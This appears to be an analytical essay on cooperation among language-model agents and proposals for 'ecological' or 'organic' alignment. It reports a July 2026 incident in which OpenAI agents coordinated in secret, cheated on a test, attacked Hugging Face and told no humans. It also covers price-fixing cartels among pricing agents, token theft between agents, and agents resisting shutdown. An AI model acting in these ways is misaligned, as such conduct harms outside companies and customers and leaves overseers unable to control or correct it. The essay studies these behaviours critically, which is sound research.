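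For example, suppose five agents contribute 20 each and the sixth contributes 18. The total is 118, so the group misses its target. At p = 0.9, the sixth agent can expect to keep a tenth of its remaining 22 units, or 2.2, while the others can expect to keep 2. The sixth agent therefore looks successful compared with the rest of its group. But agents in a group that reached the target keep 20 each, so comparing agents across groups shows that contributing 2 units less was a mistake.

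The switch from Qwen to Gemini happened with as few as seven or eight agents in the population, even though groups still had six players. A larger population can therefore help cooperation, while larger groups made cooperation harder in Willis and colleagues' simulations. A larger population didn't help at low risk, where selection favoured Qwen in both populations. The winners also changed when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the models.

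### Prompts, strategies and trained models

These experiments differ in what they copied during selection. Vallinder and Hughes passed on written strategies, and Pilgrim and colleagues copied system prompts. Zúñiga Bolívar copied attitudes, each drawing on a fixed set of coded strategies. Willis and colleagues let users copy both an attitude and a choice of model, and Huynh and colleagues calculated the spread of whole models.

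None of these experiments retrained a model. Selecting among trained models can make the most cooperative one more common, but not more cooperative. Selecting among prompts can produce new behaviour, but only behaviour that the underlying model can write into a prompt and follow, and an operator can undo it by replacing the prompt.

To breed cooperative models, developers would have to train new models on the behaviour of successful agents, or select among newly trained versions by how well they did in a group. These experiments did neither. The closest evidence Pilgrim and colleagues cite is a 2025 study by El and Zou, who further trained models to compete for an audience's approval. The training targeted approval, but the models also showed more harmful behaviour.

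## Cooperation at outsiders' expense: the OpenAI incident of July 2026 and price collusion

None of the experiments in the previous section trained a model to cooperate, but OpenAI may have done so by accident. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to work alone found one another during a test and began to collaborate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the collaboration to earlier training in which agents had worked together on the same task. Together, the agents cheated on the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

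*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the collaboration. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies risks from AI.

### What the agents shared

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of 898 computer-security tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of these, and some were impossible to solve. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so most of the agents that communicated were stuck in the same way. About 95% of these agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

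On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas on an unauthorised message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues classified about 37,000 messages as sharing information or ideas, 19,000 as questions or requests, and 7,000 as results.

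In most cases, agents posted their findings with no clear benefit to their own task. They rarely made explicit offers of help in return for help. Posting a message takes an agent very little effort, so this resembles the test of free information-sharing in which o3 held data back to bargain with. Some agents in that test refused to cooperate despite instructions to do so, whereas these agents cooperated even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart.

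About ten hours after the board founder's first message, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget asked the founder for its notes. The founder sent them, reasoning that the newcomer "can take over research". The newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the newcomer.

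Free-riding is easy in a group like this. An agent could have worked only on its own task while urging the others to do the research that everyone needed. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents doing this, though agents did prefer work that would also help themselves, and a few concentrated on their own tasks throughout. One agent's success took nothing from another's, so agents had no reason to hold each other back. The incident is therefore little evidence of how such cooperation would fare if only some of the agents could pass.

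### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's projects depended on experiments that could make the agent running them fail its own task. Long-running agents tried to recruit volunteers, mostly among agents with little budget left. One volunteer ran a risky experiment at another agent's urging and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings not to repeat it.

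Direct reciprocity can't account for this kind of help. An agent whose run ends can't receive anything in return, so w, the chance of meeting again, is zero. The condition w ≥ c/b then holds only if c is also zero, meaning the helper has nothing to lose. Many of the volunteers seem to have had little to lose, because their budgets were nearly gone or they believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing. Low budgets had the opposite effect in the two-agent Sugarscape test, where agents needed energy to stay alive and some starving agents killed for it. The volunteers' remaining budgets were worth little to those who expected to fail.

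Recruiters also put pressure on agents that had more to lose. One agent, which still had a very large budget, worried that the experiment would throw away its chance. Others told it to go ahead, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter argued that the agent couldn't score anyway, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. The agent appears to have run the experiment, although the investigators were not certain.

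At least one agent did the same calculation and backed out of one of these types of experiment, which it had proposed and others had tried. Minutes before submitting its own work, it decided that the risk to its task outweighed what the group would learn.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues made a rough count of motives for the attack on Hugging Face. They had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason those agents gave in their reasoning, so one agent could have several tags. Of the 100, 21 gave helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour as a reason. 97 were looking for information about how the test was scored, 89 for solutions or records of other attempts, and 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not check the tags closely.

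On this evidence, most agents joined because they hoped to find something useful for their own task, and a minority joined out of concern for others. These motives are hard to separate, though, because information about the scoring would have helped every agent on the board. The tags also cover only the decision to join the attack. The self-risking experiments are better evidence that agents were willing to help others, since the agents running them stood to gain nothing from the results.

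The group gained nothing either. According to OpenAI, the agents had misunderstood how the company graded the test, and their work did not improve their scores.

The agents helped without being instructed to, but their training had played a part. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work and communicate with each other, and during training it found rare cases in which agents without tools for this communicated anyway. Severe cases became more common over one training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from the authorised teamwork. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this, and nobody has published a comparison with a model that was not trained to work in teams.

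Their account has other limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors, and the investigators warn that the summaries may be too charitable and exaggerate how well coordinated the group was. The investigators also could not query the research model, so they could not test what its agents would have done in other circumstances. The numbers of agents and messages are much more reliable than any claim about why an agent acted.

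### Owners, holds and vetoes

Hundreds of agents were using the same files and tools, so they needed ways to avoid interfering with each other. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, call a "hold" to keep others from touching it, or announce a plan and invite vetoes.

These rules sometimes worked well. One team had a shared file that only its owner was supposed to change. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't respond, a teammate with a copy was unsure whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked at how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown to restoring the file, and restored it after nobody objected. The owner later thanked it for taking over.

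In other cases, agents followed the form of a rule without serving its purpose. One announced a riskier plan, left about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that someone had changed its files despite a hold, and planned to change them back and post a veto. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one set of agents was blocking others' work and had "ignored our pause requests".

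Holds were harder to establish than conventions that suited everyone, such as the use of mailboxes. The first agent to create a mailbox for replies never received a message in it. About five hours later, a second agent came up with the same idea because the main board was too crowded, and other agents copied it. By 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages using mailboxes. An agent that adopts a mailbox has fewer messages to search through, but an agent that respects a hold must wait while its own budget may be running down. The investigators do not describe any penalty for ignoring a hold.

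The agents also had trouble knowing whose orders to trust. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began adding digital signatures to important messages. At least 19 agents posted the keys that others needed to check these signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least once, an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Loyalty to the group and duty to people

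Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Yet of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. One explained its decision: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Vaid's experiments later found similar behaviour, with agents copying a cheat once they saw that a teammate had got away with it.

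A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and stayed out, and reports that some agents acted to stop a transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues also describe a veto on ethical grounds. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that cast the veto was probably involved in the attack, so it was objecting to one tactic and not to the attack as a whole.

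Asking the group could also lead an agent to set aside its scruples. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it had no right to run its code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although neither agent had the authority to approve it.

None of the agents told a human what the others were doing, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Their reasons for not doing so included that it wasn't their task and that they saw no easy way to reach anyone, although they didn't look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead. The agents had built a system for raising objections with one another, but it didn't include OpenAI and Hugging Face, which stood to lose most.

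### A hobby experiment with five agents

The incident prompted a small follow-up by the hobbyist blogger snats. *The agents, they just want to talk* describes two runs from September 2026, each with five GPT-5.6 agents. Every agent was instructed to "live as long as possible" on a limited budget of output tokens. Agents could read and write shared files and draw extra tokens from a common pool. They had no other task, and the prompt did not mention helping anyone.

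| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting tokens per agent | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Starting tokens in the pool | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents' names | Long random codes | "agent-1", "agent-2" and so on |
| Communication | Any shared file | One file, with every message signed |
| Outcome | A race for the pool, then cooperative notes | A race for the pool, then theft |

In the second run, the agents talked about collaborating while they took one another's tokens. One took 1,750 from another, almost 90% of a starting budget. Theft was possible only because of a coding mistake, which snats left in place after seeing what the agents did with it. The prompt never mentioned theft, so the agents worked out how to steal on their own, as they had with leaving each other notes.

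Only one run of each kind was reported, so we can't tell why the agents cooperated in the first and stole in the second. The second group had fewer tokens, but its agents also had short names, which made them easier to target. The runs do show that agents can find and talk to each other without treating each other well. Unlike in the July incident, anything one agent took was no longer available to the others.

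### Sellers that keep prices high

The agents in the July incident harmed outsiders by going beyond their task, but agents that set prices can harm outsiders while carrying out their instructions. The cooperating firms in the Cournot game did so by restricting output, and other experiments let agents choose the price directly.

The best-known of these is in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one product for 300 rounds. Each saw both sellers' past prices but only its own sales and profits, and they couldn't send messages. The prompt told each agent to maximise long-run profit. It did not suggest cooperating, avoiding price wars or punishing a rival, and it did not reveal that the rival was also an AI.

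The table uses the researchers' demand formula to compare competitive and monopoly pricing, in the version where each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller gains by changing its own price, and the monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge.

| Prices | Profit of A | Profit of B | Customers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitive (1.47) | 22.3 | 22.3 | 0 |
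| A at 1.66, B at the monopoly price (1.92) | 41.2 | 20.1 | 25.8 |
| Both at the monopoly price (1.92) | 33.7 | 33.7 | 38.8 |

*Amounts are per round. Customers' loss is measured against competitive prices.*

The sellers face a social dilemma in which charging a high price is the cooperative move. Seller A earns 7.4 more in one round by undercutting B, but loses 11.5 in each later round if B responds with competitive prices from then on. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable as long as A values the next round at more than about 39% of the current one. When the sellers cooperate, they gain a combined 22.9, but their customers lose 38.8. Sales also drop from 94 units per round to 73, so some people go without the product.

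Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices were above the competitive level with both. One prompt repeated that the agent should protect its profits, and the sellers' combined profit under it came close to a monopoly's. The other pointed out that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor, and prices were lower than with the first. Neither prompt appears to invite collusion, so a regulator reading them would have had trouble telling which would cost customers more.

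The agents behaved much like the reciprocators of evolutionary theory. When one cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the response faded over several rounds. The prospect of retaliation also affected their prices. Of the more than 88,000 sentences in the agents' notes, only 239 were about price wars, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because such sentences were so rare, Fish and colleagues tested whether they affected prices. When they returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set a substantially higher price.

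High prices also emerged with the newer GPT-5.2, and when the researchers added random noise, gave the firms unequal demand or let different kinds of pricing agent compete. *Robot teamups* (Richter, 2025) describes a separate experiment in which two agents selling an identical product cooperated to raise profits, although the prompts avoided phrases such as "you may cooperate". Stanford Computational Antitrust published another two-seller simulation with the same general result.

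Simpler software could collude on prices before language models were in use. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, programs that learned by trial and error came to charge high prices without communicating. They punished price cuts for a time, then returned to cooperation. Fish and colleagues point out that such programs need long and costly training first, whereas a language model can start at once.

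### When high prices hold

The way a company sets up its agents can matter as much as the prompt. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning programs end up pricing close to cost there. Language-model agents kept prices well above that level when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. When the agents instead received a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing plan only every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level.

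The two arrangements differ in several respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause. It fits the theory of reciprocity, because an agent that doesn't see a rival's price cut can hardly respond to it. But hiding that information wasn't always enough to bring prices down to cost. In some mixed markets, one agent kept returning to a high price and the other, which couldn't see that price, learned to sell just below it, so both stayed above cost without any stable agreement.

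Differences between sellers can also break up cooperation. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows that high prices are harder to sustain when one seller is less patient than the other, because the less patient seller is more tempted to undercut. Using the same model may make collusion easier, and *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how this can happen between two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that research on pricing algorithms mostly concerns markets with two sellers, while both theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more. In the simulations of public goods, cooperation was also harder to sustain in larger groups.

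Some agents make explicit agreements when they can communicate. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, sellers told to maximise their profit used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. Models from every major developer did this without being told to collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's business simulations. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 95%. In a separate contest between vending businesses, which included models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed collusion.

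Such agreements don't always last. In a later vending contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email one another. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on the same busy street. According to an account quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others accepted, it cut its own price to $2.14. This undercut its rivals, but customers who bought from it saved only one cent a bottle.

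## The proposals: alignment through survival pressure and through shared identity

The sellers that fixed prices cooperated because it made them money at their customers' expense. Ecological alignment also relies on agents cooperating because they benefit, so its supporters have to explain why agents would benefit from serving people and not from exploiting them. Masumori and Ikegami would make an agent's survival depend on how well it fits in with society. The research company Softmax wants agents and people to become parts of a larger whole, so that an agent would care about people much as it cares about itself.

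### The argument from survival pressure

Masumori and Ikegami set out their proposal in two paragraphs of their paper's discussion section. It has roughly five steps:

1. Agents sometimes put their own survival before their task, so control from above won't be enough.
2. Agents that act in line with society's values gain resources and support, and therefore last longer.
3. Developers have to keep revising the rules and training they impose from above, because society keeps changing.
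4. Agents under survival pressure adjust to these changes by themselves.
5. If agents come to take part in society in their own right, their alignment must therefore grow out of the pressures that sustain cooperation among people and animals.

Only the first step rests on an experiment, the treasure task, in which four models mostly failed to cross the poison. The rest is an untested suggestion. Masumori and Ikegami don't specify who would hand out the resources, how to measure an agent's fit with society's values, or what should happen when those values conflict.

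Survival pressure could improve conduct in two ways, which the proposal doesn't separate. An agent might foresee running out of resources and behave better, or it might carry on as before, run out and be replaced by a better-behaved agent. Replacement can work where foresight fails, as the experiments with token prices showed, but only if something also produces varied agents and copies the successful ones.

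The second step most needs defending. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour agents with undesirable traits. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when nobody will notice. It may rarely do so, but it gains when it does, and other companies then copy it.

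The strength of this argument depends on enforcement. If an illegal shortcut earns 10 and the fine is 100, the shortcut is profitable on average as long as people catch fewer than one offender in ten. Agents that respect society's values do better only where someone has made violating them unprofitable, so people would have to make the second step true and keep it true.

That weakens the third and fourth steps too. Prices, fines and funding conditions go out of date just as rules do, and somebody has to revise them. Adaptation also comes late, because an agent that no longer fits has to do something wrong and suffer a loss before anything changes. That may be tolerable for an agent that recommends films, but not for one that runs a power grid. Agents that adapt to whatever a society rewards will also adapt to its corruption, as readily as they adapt to its ideals.

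### Softmax and the larger self

Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded Softmax in San Francisco. It had about ten people when it became public in 2025. Softmax's *Align to flourish* describes alignment between individuals as sharing fundamental goals. In organic alignment, individuals who depend on one another take on the common goal of the whole group's healthy development and flourishing.

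Softmax's main example is the body. Liver cells and muscle cells do different things from day to day, but both serve the organism. Softmax describes the organism as a new individual whose goals are more than the sum of its cells' goals. The company sees the same process in animal packs and in human families, teams and nations, and it wants a mathematical theory of it.

A shared goal would give an agent a reason to help another even if the two will never meet again. In the earlier example, the helper loses 1 and the other agent gains 3. If the helper counts the other's gain as worth a fraction a of its own, it helps when 3a > 1, that is, when a is more than one third. If a is 1, the agent makes no distinction between itself and the other, and it helps whenever the total gain exceeds the total loss.

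This would be an improvement on reciprocity, which fails when agents expect to part or die. But the result also depends on who belongs to the group. If each act of help takes 5 from an outsider, an agent that cares fully about its partner and not at all about the outsider still sees a gain of 2. It declines to help only if it gives the outsider's loss more than two fifths of the weight it gives its own. A shared identity therefore aligns agents with people only if it includes people, and a stronger bond among the agents alone could make matters worse.

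Softmax also argues against the usual approach, which it calls hierarchical alignment. It says control works well until the person in charge or the rules are wrong, which will happen more often as the subordinate gets smarter. Control therefore works best on weak AI, where people need it least. In organic alignment, Softmax argues, greater intelligence makes an agent better at aligning itself.

The first half of this argument is persuasive. The second half assumes that the agent is already trying to stay aligned, since greater intelligence would also help an agent pursue some other goal. In a Twitter exchange, Shear accepted a version of this condition, that intelligence makes alignment more robust once agents share the same "attractor basin", meaning a set of states that tend to lead back to the same place. Getting agents into that basin is the harder problem.

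### Cancer and coups

The drawback of organic alignment, according to Shear, is that every agent has to keep aligning itself indefinitely, and any step can go wrong. Shear compared the resulting failures to cancer, in which some cells stop serving the body and multiply while the rest carry on as before. Shear compared the failures of hierarchical alignment to coups, in which someone takes over the top position and gains control of the whole chain of command.

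Suppose, as a made-up example, that an organic group has 1,000 agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of going astray on any day, independently of the others. Over 30 days, about three of them will go astray, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. A hierarchy of 1,000 agents whose single head is equally reliable has a 0.3% chance of failing in the same month, but if the head fails, all 1,000 agents go astray. The organic group's safety therefore depends on containing the agents that go astray, since at least one almost certainly will.

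The example no longer holds if all the agents run on the same model, and such a group could have the weaknesses of both arrangements. Whatever leads one agent astray may lead most of them astray at the same time, including those that were supposed to contain the problem.

When asked whether organic alignment assumes that defending is easier than attacking, Shear replied that cells have to try to stay aligned and be good at it, and that a body also needs an immune system. Organic alignment therefore includes policing, in the form of this immune system.

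Animal bodies have another safeguard that groups of agents lack. Almost all of an animal's cells descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, and a liver cell's genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm. A cell that multiplies at the body's expense therefore leaves no lasting descendants, except in a few rare contagious cancers. An agent, however, could abandon its group and keep running elsewhere. People form loyal groups without being clones, which supports Softmax's case, but they cooperate much less reliably than the cells in a body.

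### From small groups to people

Softmax plans to build organic alignment in stages. It starts with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many agents learn at once by trial and error, repeating what earned a reward. This is difficult because each agent's surroundings consist largely of other agents that are also changing. If small groups learn to align, they are supposed to form larger and more capable agents, which learn to align with one another. The cycle repeats until the agents can align organically with people.

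This plan includes people only at the last stage, when the agents are most capable and already belong to collectives with their own goals. Until then, it can succeed only at aligning agents with one another. The plan would be safer if people were among the partners from the start.

Softmax's *research that inspires us* describes organic alignment as starting from ordinary cooperation through trade and game theory, which it calls "the seed of care". Organic alignment therefore starts with the same self-interested exchange as the reciprocity experiments, and its distinctive claim is that this exchange can grow into care. An experimenter could test this on a small scale by letting agents learn in a group where each depends on the others, then making one member useless to the others and recording whether they still help it.

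Softmax's public work so far is mostly games. In Cogs vs Clips, part of its Alignment League Benchmark, teammates can communicate only by moving and by showing symbols such as a heart, so they have to learn shared conventions. The team gets one collective score, which puts the game at the first step of the spontaneity scale, where cooperation is the stated goal. The game can measure how well agents coordinate, but not whether an agent comes to care about a partner whose interests differ from its own.

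Softmax has since retired the software package for these games, and PyPI's *cogames* directs users to a successor called Coworld. By November 2026, Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* offered leagues in which people and their coding agents build players for multiplayer games, along with tools for creating new games. The leagues involve people much earlier than the staged plan did, though more as coaches and competitors than as members of a common whole.

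In one of the games listed in Softmax's *Division standings*, language-model agents negotiate, give one another tokens called Hearts, and elect a consul who taxes everyone and divides the proceeds. The agent with the most Hearts at the end wins. An agent that put the group first would have no particular advantage, so agents rise in the league table by bargaining well. Softmax expects the cooperation and negotiation skills that agents learn in its leagues to carry over into the real world, but good results in the games can't show that they will.

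The company's publications are mostly essays and talks. Softmax's *Media* page lists a technical overview from July 2025 on using multi-agent learning to evolve cooperation. Its *Writing* page lists an April 2026 piece on teaching AI to "supercooperate" and two October 2026 essays in which Bloomin and Shear discuss where trust in AI comes from and survey the main approaches to alignment. None of the titles or descriptions reports that a group of agents has merged into a more capable one, which is the first result required by the staged plan.

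### Why ecosystems have predators

Both proposals take nature as a model of cooperation. Miller and Drexler (1988) had already concluded in *Comparative Ecology* that nature was the wrong ecosystem to copy for getting useful work out of competing programs. They argue that interactions are mainly predatory in biological ecosystems and mainly exchanges in markets.

Miller and Drexler look at an ecosystem's rules and work out which strategies can last under them. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no other strategy can spread. They illustrate this with Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments, in which programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations. They call a program that always cooperates a sucker, and one that always defects a simple kind of con man. Tit for tat, which won both tournaments, cooperates first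 and then copies the other player's last move.

| Points over 200 moves | Against a sucker | Against tit for tat | Against a con man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucker | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 600 | 600 | 199 |
| Con man | 1,000 | 204 | 200 |

With these payoffs, con men outscore tit for tat whenever suckers are at least as common as tit-for-tat players. The con men then drive out the suckers they exploit, and tit for tat takes over. Cooperation lasts if enough players retaliate.

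Biology works differently. Animals can take energy from one another and waste it, but they can't create it by interacting. Predators therefore develop better "teeth" and prey develop better "armor", in an arms race that leaves both worse off. Even plants compete wastefully. Trees put much of their growth into trunks that mainly serve to hold their leaves above those of other trees.

In Miller and Drexler's idealised market, nobody can fake another agent's identity or take anything without its owner's consent. An agent that wants something has to offer the owner something they value more. The stable strategy is to be honest and productive as a seller and wary as a buyer. Sellers still compete, but by trying to be more useful to their customers.

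By this standard, the Sugarscape world was a biological kind of ecosystem, because agents could take energy by force and had nothing to sell. We would expect some attacks under these rules when food runs out, even if the agents had no survival instinct. The same goes for the thefts in snats's hobby experiment. Much of the difference between biological and human societies comes from rules against taking things by force, but Masumori and Ikegami treat both as examples of the same adaptive pressure.

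Miller and Drexler thought that software could enforce such rules perfectly, like laws of physics. The July 2026 incident, in which agents got round the barriers between them, makes that harder to believe. Miller and Drexler also expected computational markets to need no shared resource that anyone could overuse, but the four households in the energy experiment depended on one.

Even a perfect ban on theft would leave problems that Miller and Drexler acknowledge, including fraud, monopolies and the underfunding of public goods. To prevent fraud, an authority would have to understand every promise one program makes to another, and to prevent monopolies it would have to decide what counts as anti-competitive. The vending agents that fixed prices stole nothing, so a ban on theft would not have prevented their cartel.

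### If people hand out the resources

One objection is that ecological alignment is unsafe if agents can get resources anywhere, because selection then favours whatever gets the most. Having people decide who receives resources would bring back control from above, so the approach would no longer really be ecological.

Miller and Drexler describe an early case of the first problem in EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that developed its own rules of thumb. Some of these rules rated how interesting the others were, and higher-rated rules received more computing time. One rule reached the highest possible rating just by listing itself as a creator of whatever the program rated as interesting. Lenat contained such parasitic rules by preventing some of the rating rules from evolving, which also kept them from improving.

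Their alternative was a currency that no program could create. A group of useless programs could still praise and pay one another, but the group would gain no money overall and would eventually go broke. New money would come only from outside, ultimately from people who wanted a problem solved.

So people remain in charge here, but they act more like a customer, who pays for the result and leaves the method to the seller, than a manager, who tells workers what to do at each step. People could change what they reward without rewriting the agents' rules, which preserves some of what Masumori and Ikegami want from adaptation. This seems the best reading of their proposal, although they don't put it this way.

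Paying for results works only as well as people can judge them. Hendrycks cites Volkswagen, which installed software that lowered its cars' emissions only during official tests. Vaid's agents similarly copied a cheat that an automatic check had accepted. A customer who doesn't check the work is like a sucker in Axelrod's tournament, and agents that deceive people can prosper if there are enough such customers. Someone who is harmed by an agent's work but has no money has no say.

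### Agents that resist correction

Masumori and Ikegami acknowledge that a survival instinct can conflict with an agent's assigned objectives and make it harder to control. Their proposal would strengthen the link between good conduct and survival. An agent that wants to go on running has a reason to please people, but also to stop them from shutting it down or retraining it. Hendrycks expects self-preserving agents to persuade their overseers that off switches are a liability. Some might also become so involved in power grids or finance that nobody could remove them safely.

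Selection doesn't always favour the individual's survival, which partly answers this objection. Hendrycks gives the example of bacteria that form chains, in which about one cell in ten kills itself to supply nitrogen to the rest. The trait persists because the surviving cells carry the same genes. Developers could similarly make more copies of models whose agents accept shutdown, and retire models whose agents resist it. Willingness to be shut down would then spread, even though the agents that were shut down gained nothing.

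This would mean selecting among models, not just starving individual agents, and people would have to control the copying. It might also favour agents that accept correction only when someone is watching. Hendrycks draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that thousands of generations of punishment have not removed predatory tendencies from human populations, because people who have them behave well when they might be caught. The evidence on current models is mixed. In *SurvAIval*, telling agents they were in an evaluation reduced resistance only slightly, but resistance was common either way.

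A different problem with organic alignment is that an agent that shares the group's goal might refuse correction because it believes the correction would hurt the group. Either the agent or the person correcting it could be wrong, and people most need the ability to correct the agent when neither side can convince the other. A plan for organic alignment therefore needs a way to settle such disputes. The body can't serve as a model for this, because cells and organisms don't have them.

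Greater intelligence may not settle them either. Hendrycks points out that trusting smarter AI to become moral requires three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people when AI acts on them, and that AI will choose to follow them. Softmax relies on shared goals instead, so it does not need the first assumption, but it still needs agents to interpret the group's flourishing in a way that is good for the people in it.

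### When agents no longer need people

Hendrycks argues that reciprocity will protect people only while they remain useful to AI. He points out that people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, because ravens have little to offer in return. Agents far more capable than people could likewise continue to trade with one another and leave people out.

Under the reciprocity condition, w ≥ c/b, the less an agent gains from people's help (b), the higher its chance of meeting them again (w) must be for cooperation to be worthwhile. If c is 1 and b falls from 3 to 1.25, the required chance rises from one third to 80%. If b falls below 1, even the certainty of meeting again isn't enough.

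Competition between groups wouldn't necessarily help. Hendrycks argues that a mixed group of people and AI does better than an all-AI group only if the people add something. Otherwise the AI members gain by leaving, or the mixed group loses to its rivals.

People could try to remain necessary through ownership rather than ability. If people own the electricity and computer chips, and agents can't seize them, even a far more capable agent has to buy what it needs. Standard trade theory supports this up to a point, since a party that is better at everything still gains by leaving some work to others. But the theory doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on, and it applies only as long as the stronger party can't take what it wants. People may also come to need agents more over time, which would make it harder for them to withhold anything.

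Another possible answer is Softmax's view that care begins with mutual need but doesn't permanently depend on it. People go on looking after parents who can no longer do anything for them, so care can outlast usefulness. But Softmax also makes interdependence a condition for organic alignment, and whether an agent's care would survive the end of that interdependence is an empirical question. A reader commenting on *Alignment first, intelligence later* suggests that aligned AIs might come to see people as parasites on the larger whole, and points out that organic alignment among people has produced rulers like Stalin and Mao.

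The second example is a problem for any group that treats its own flourishing as the highest goal. People can sincerely serve a nation or movement and still follow a leader who destroys many of its members. A coup and organic alignment can coexist in this case because the leader's power comes from the members' loyalty.

### Copies that favour each other

A society of agents might contain millions of copies of a few models. Biologists have a rule for when selection favours help between relatives, Hamilton's rule, which requires rb > c, where r measures how closely the two are related. For exact copies r is 1, so any help that benefits the recipient more than it costs the helper can spread. Between AI and people, r is effectively zero, and no benefit is large enough. (One sentence in Hendrycks's paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but the argument depends on the correct version.)

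Hendrycks concludes that kin selection would make AIs favour one another over people. This is a prediction about many generations of copying, and developers currently decide which models to train and keep, so it doesn't show that today's models have such a bias. The labelling test by Cassel and colleagues does provide some direct evidence of favouritism, as Claude Opus 4.8 was more generous to an agent it took for a copy of itself. But the label mattered more than the actual relationship, and the test compared the model's generosity towards different AIs, not towards AIs and people.

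If labels cause much of the favouritism, developers could hide them, at least until agents learned to recognise each other's style. They could also mix models within a group and have one developer's model check another's work. People can also choose which agents they deal with. Miller and Drexler expect wary buyers to switch sellers after a bad deal and to warn others. This protects well against a single dishonest agent, but does little if every available agent runs on the same model or belongs to the same cartel.

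### Who does the policing

Partner choice and shared loyalty don't rule out agents that want neither partners nor a group to be loyal to. In SayIt's *Conversation with plex* (2025), one speaker warns that without a robust system at the top for punishing defectors, "the weeds grow step by step". The speaker adds that communities that spend their resources on looking after their members could lose to those that spend everything on growth. The other speaker agrees that this could happen even to a caring community with a stable system of government, so alignment within a group doesn't guarantee that it will withstand a less aligned rival.

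Hendrycks thinks cooperators could band together to stop defectors from exploiting them, as people in some societies do against would-be bullies. This is more promising than relying on reciprocity or kinship, because it doesn't require everyone to be good. But agents can leave the punishing to others, so the group needs a way to reward or require it.

Whom the police protect matters just as much. The holds and vetoes in the July 2026 incident mostly protected the agents' shared work, not the company they attacked. Similarly, an immune system protects its own body from invaders and from the body's own cells, but it doesn't protect other bodies. If people want protection from a group of agents, the group's police have to protect them too, or they have to run a police force of their own.

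### Ecology as a way to measure risk

Some researchers use ecology for the more modest purpose of helping people assess and govern AI. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three indicators of risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Using these indicators doesn't require assuming that an ecosystem of agents will turn out well.

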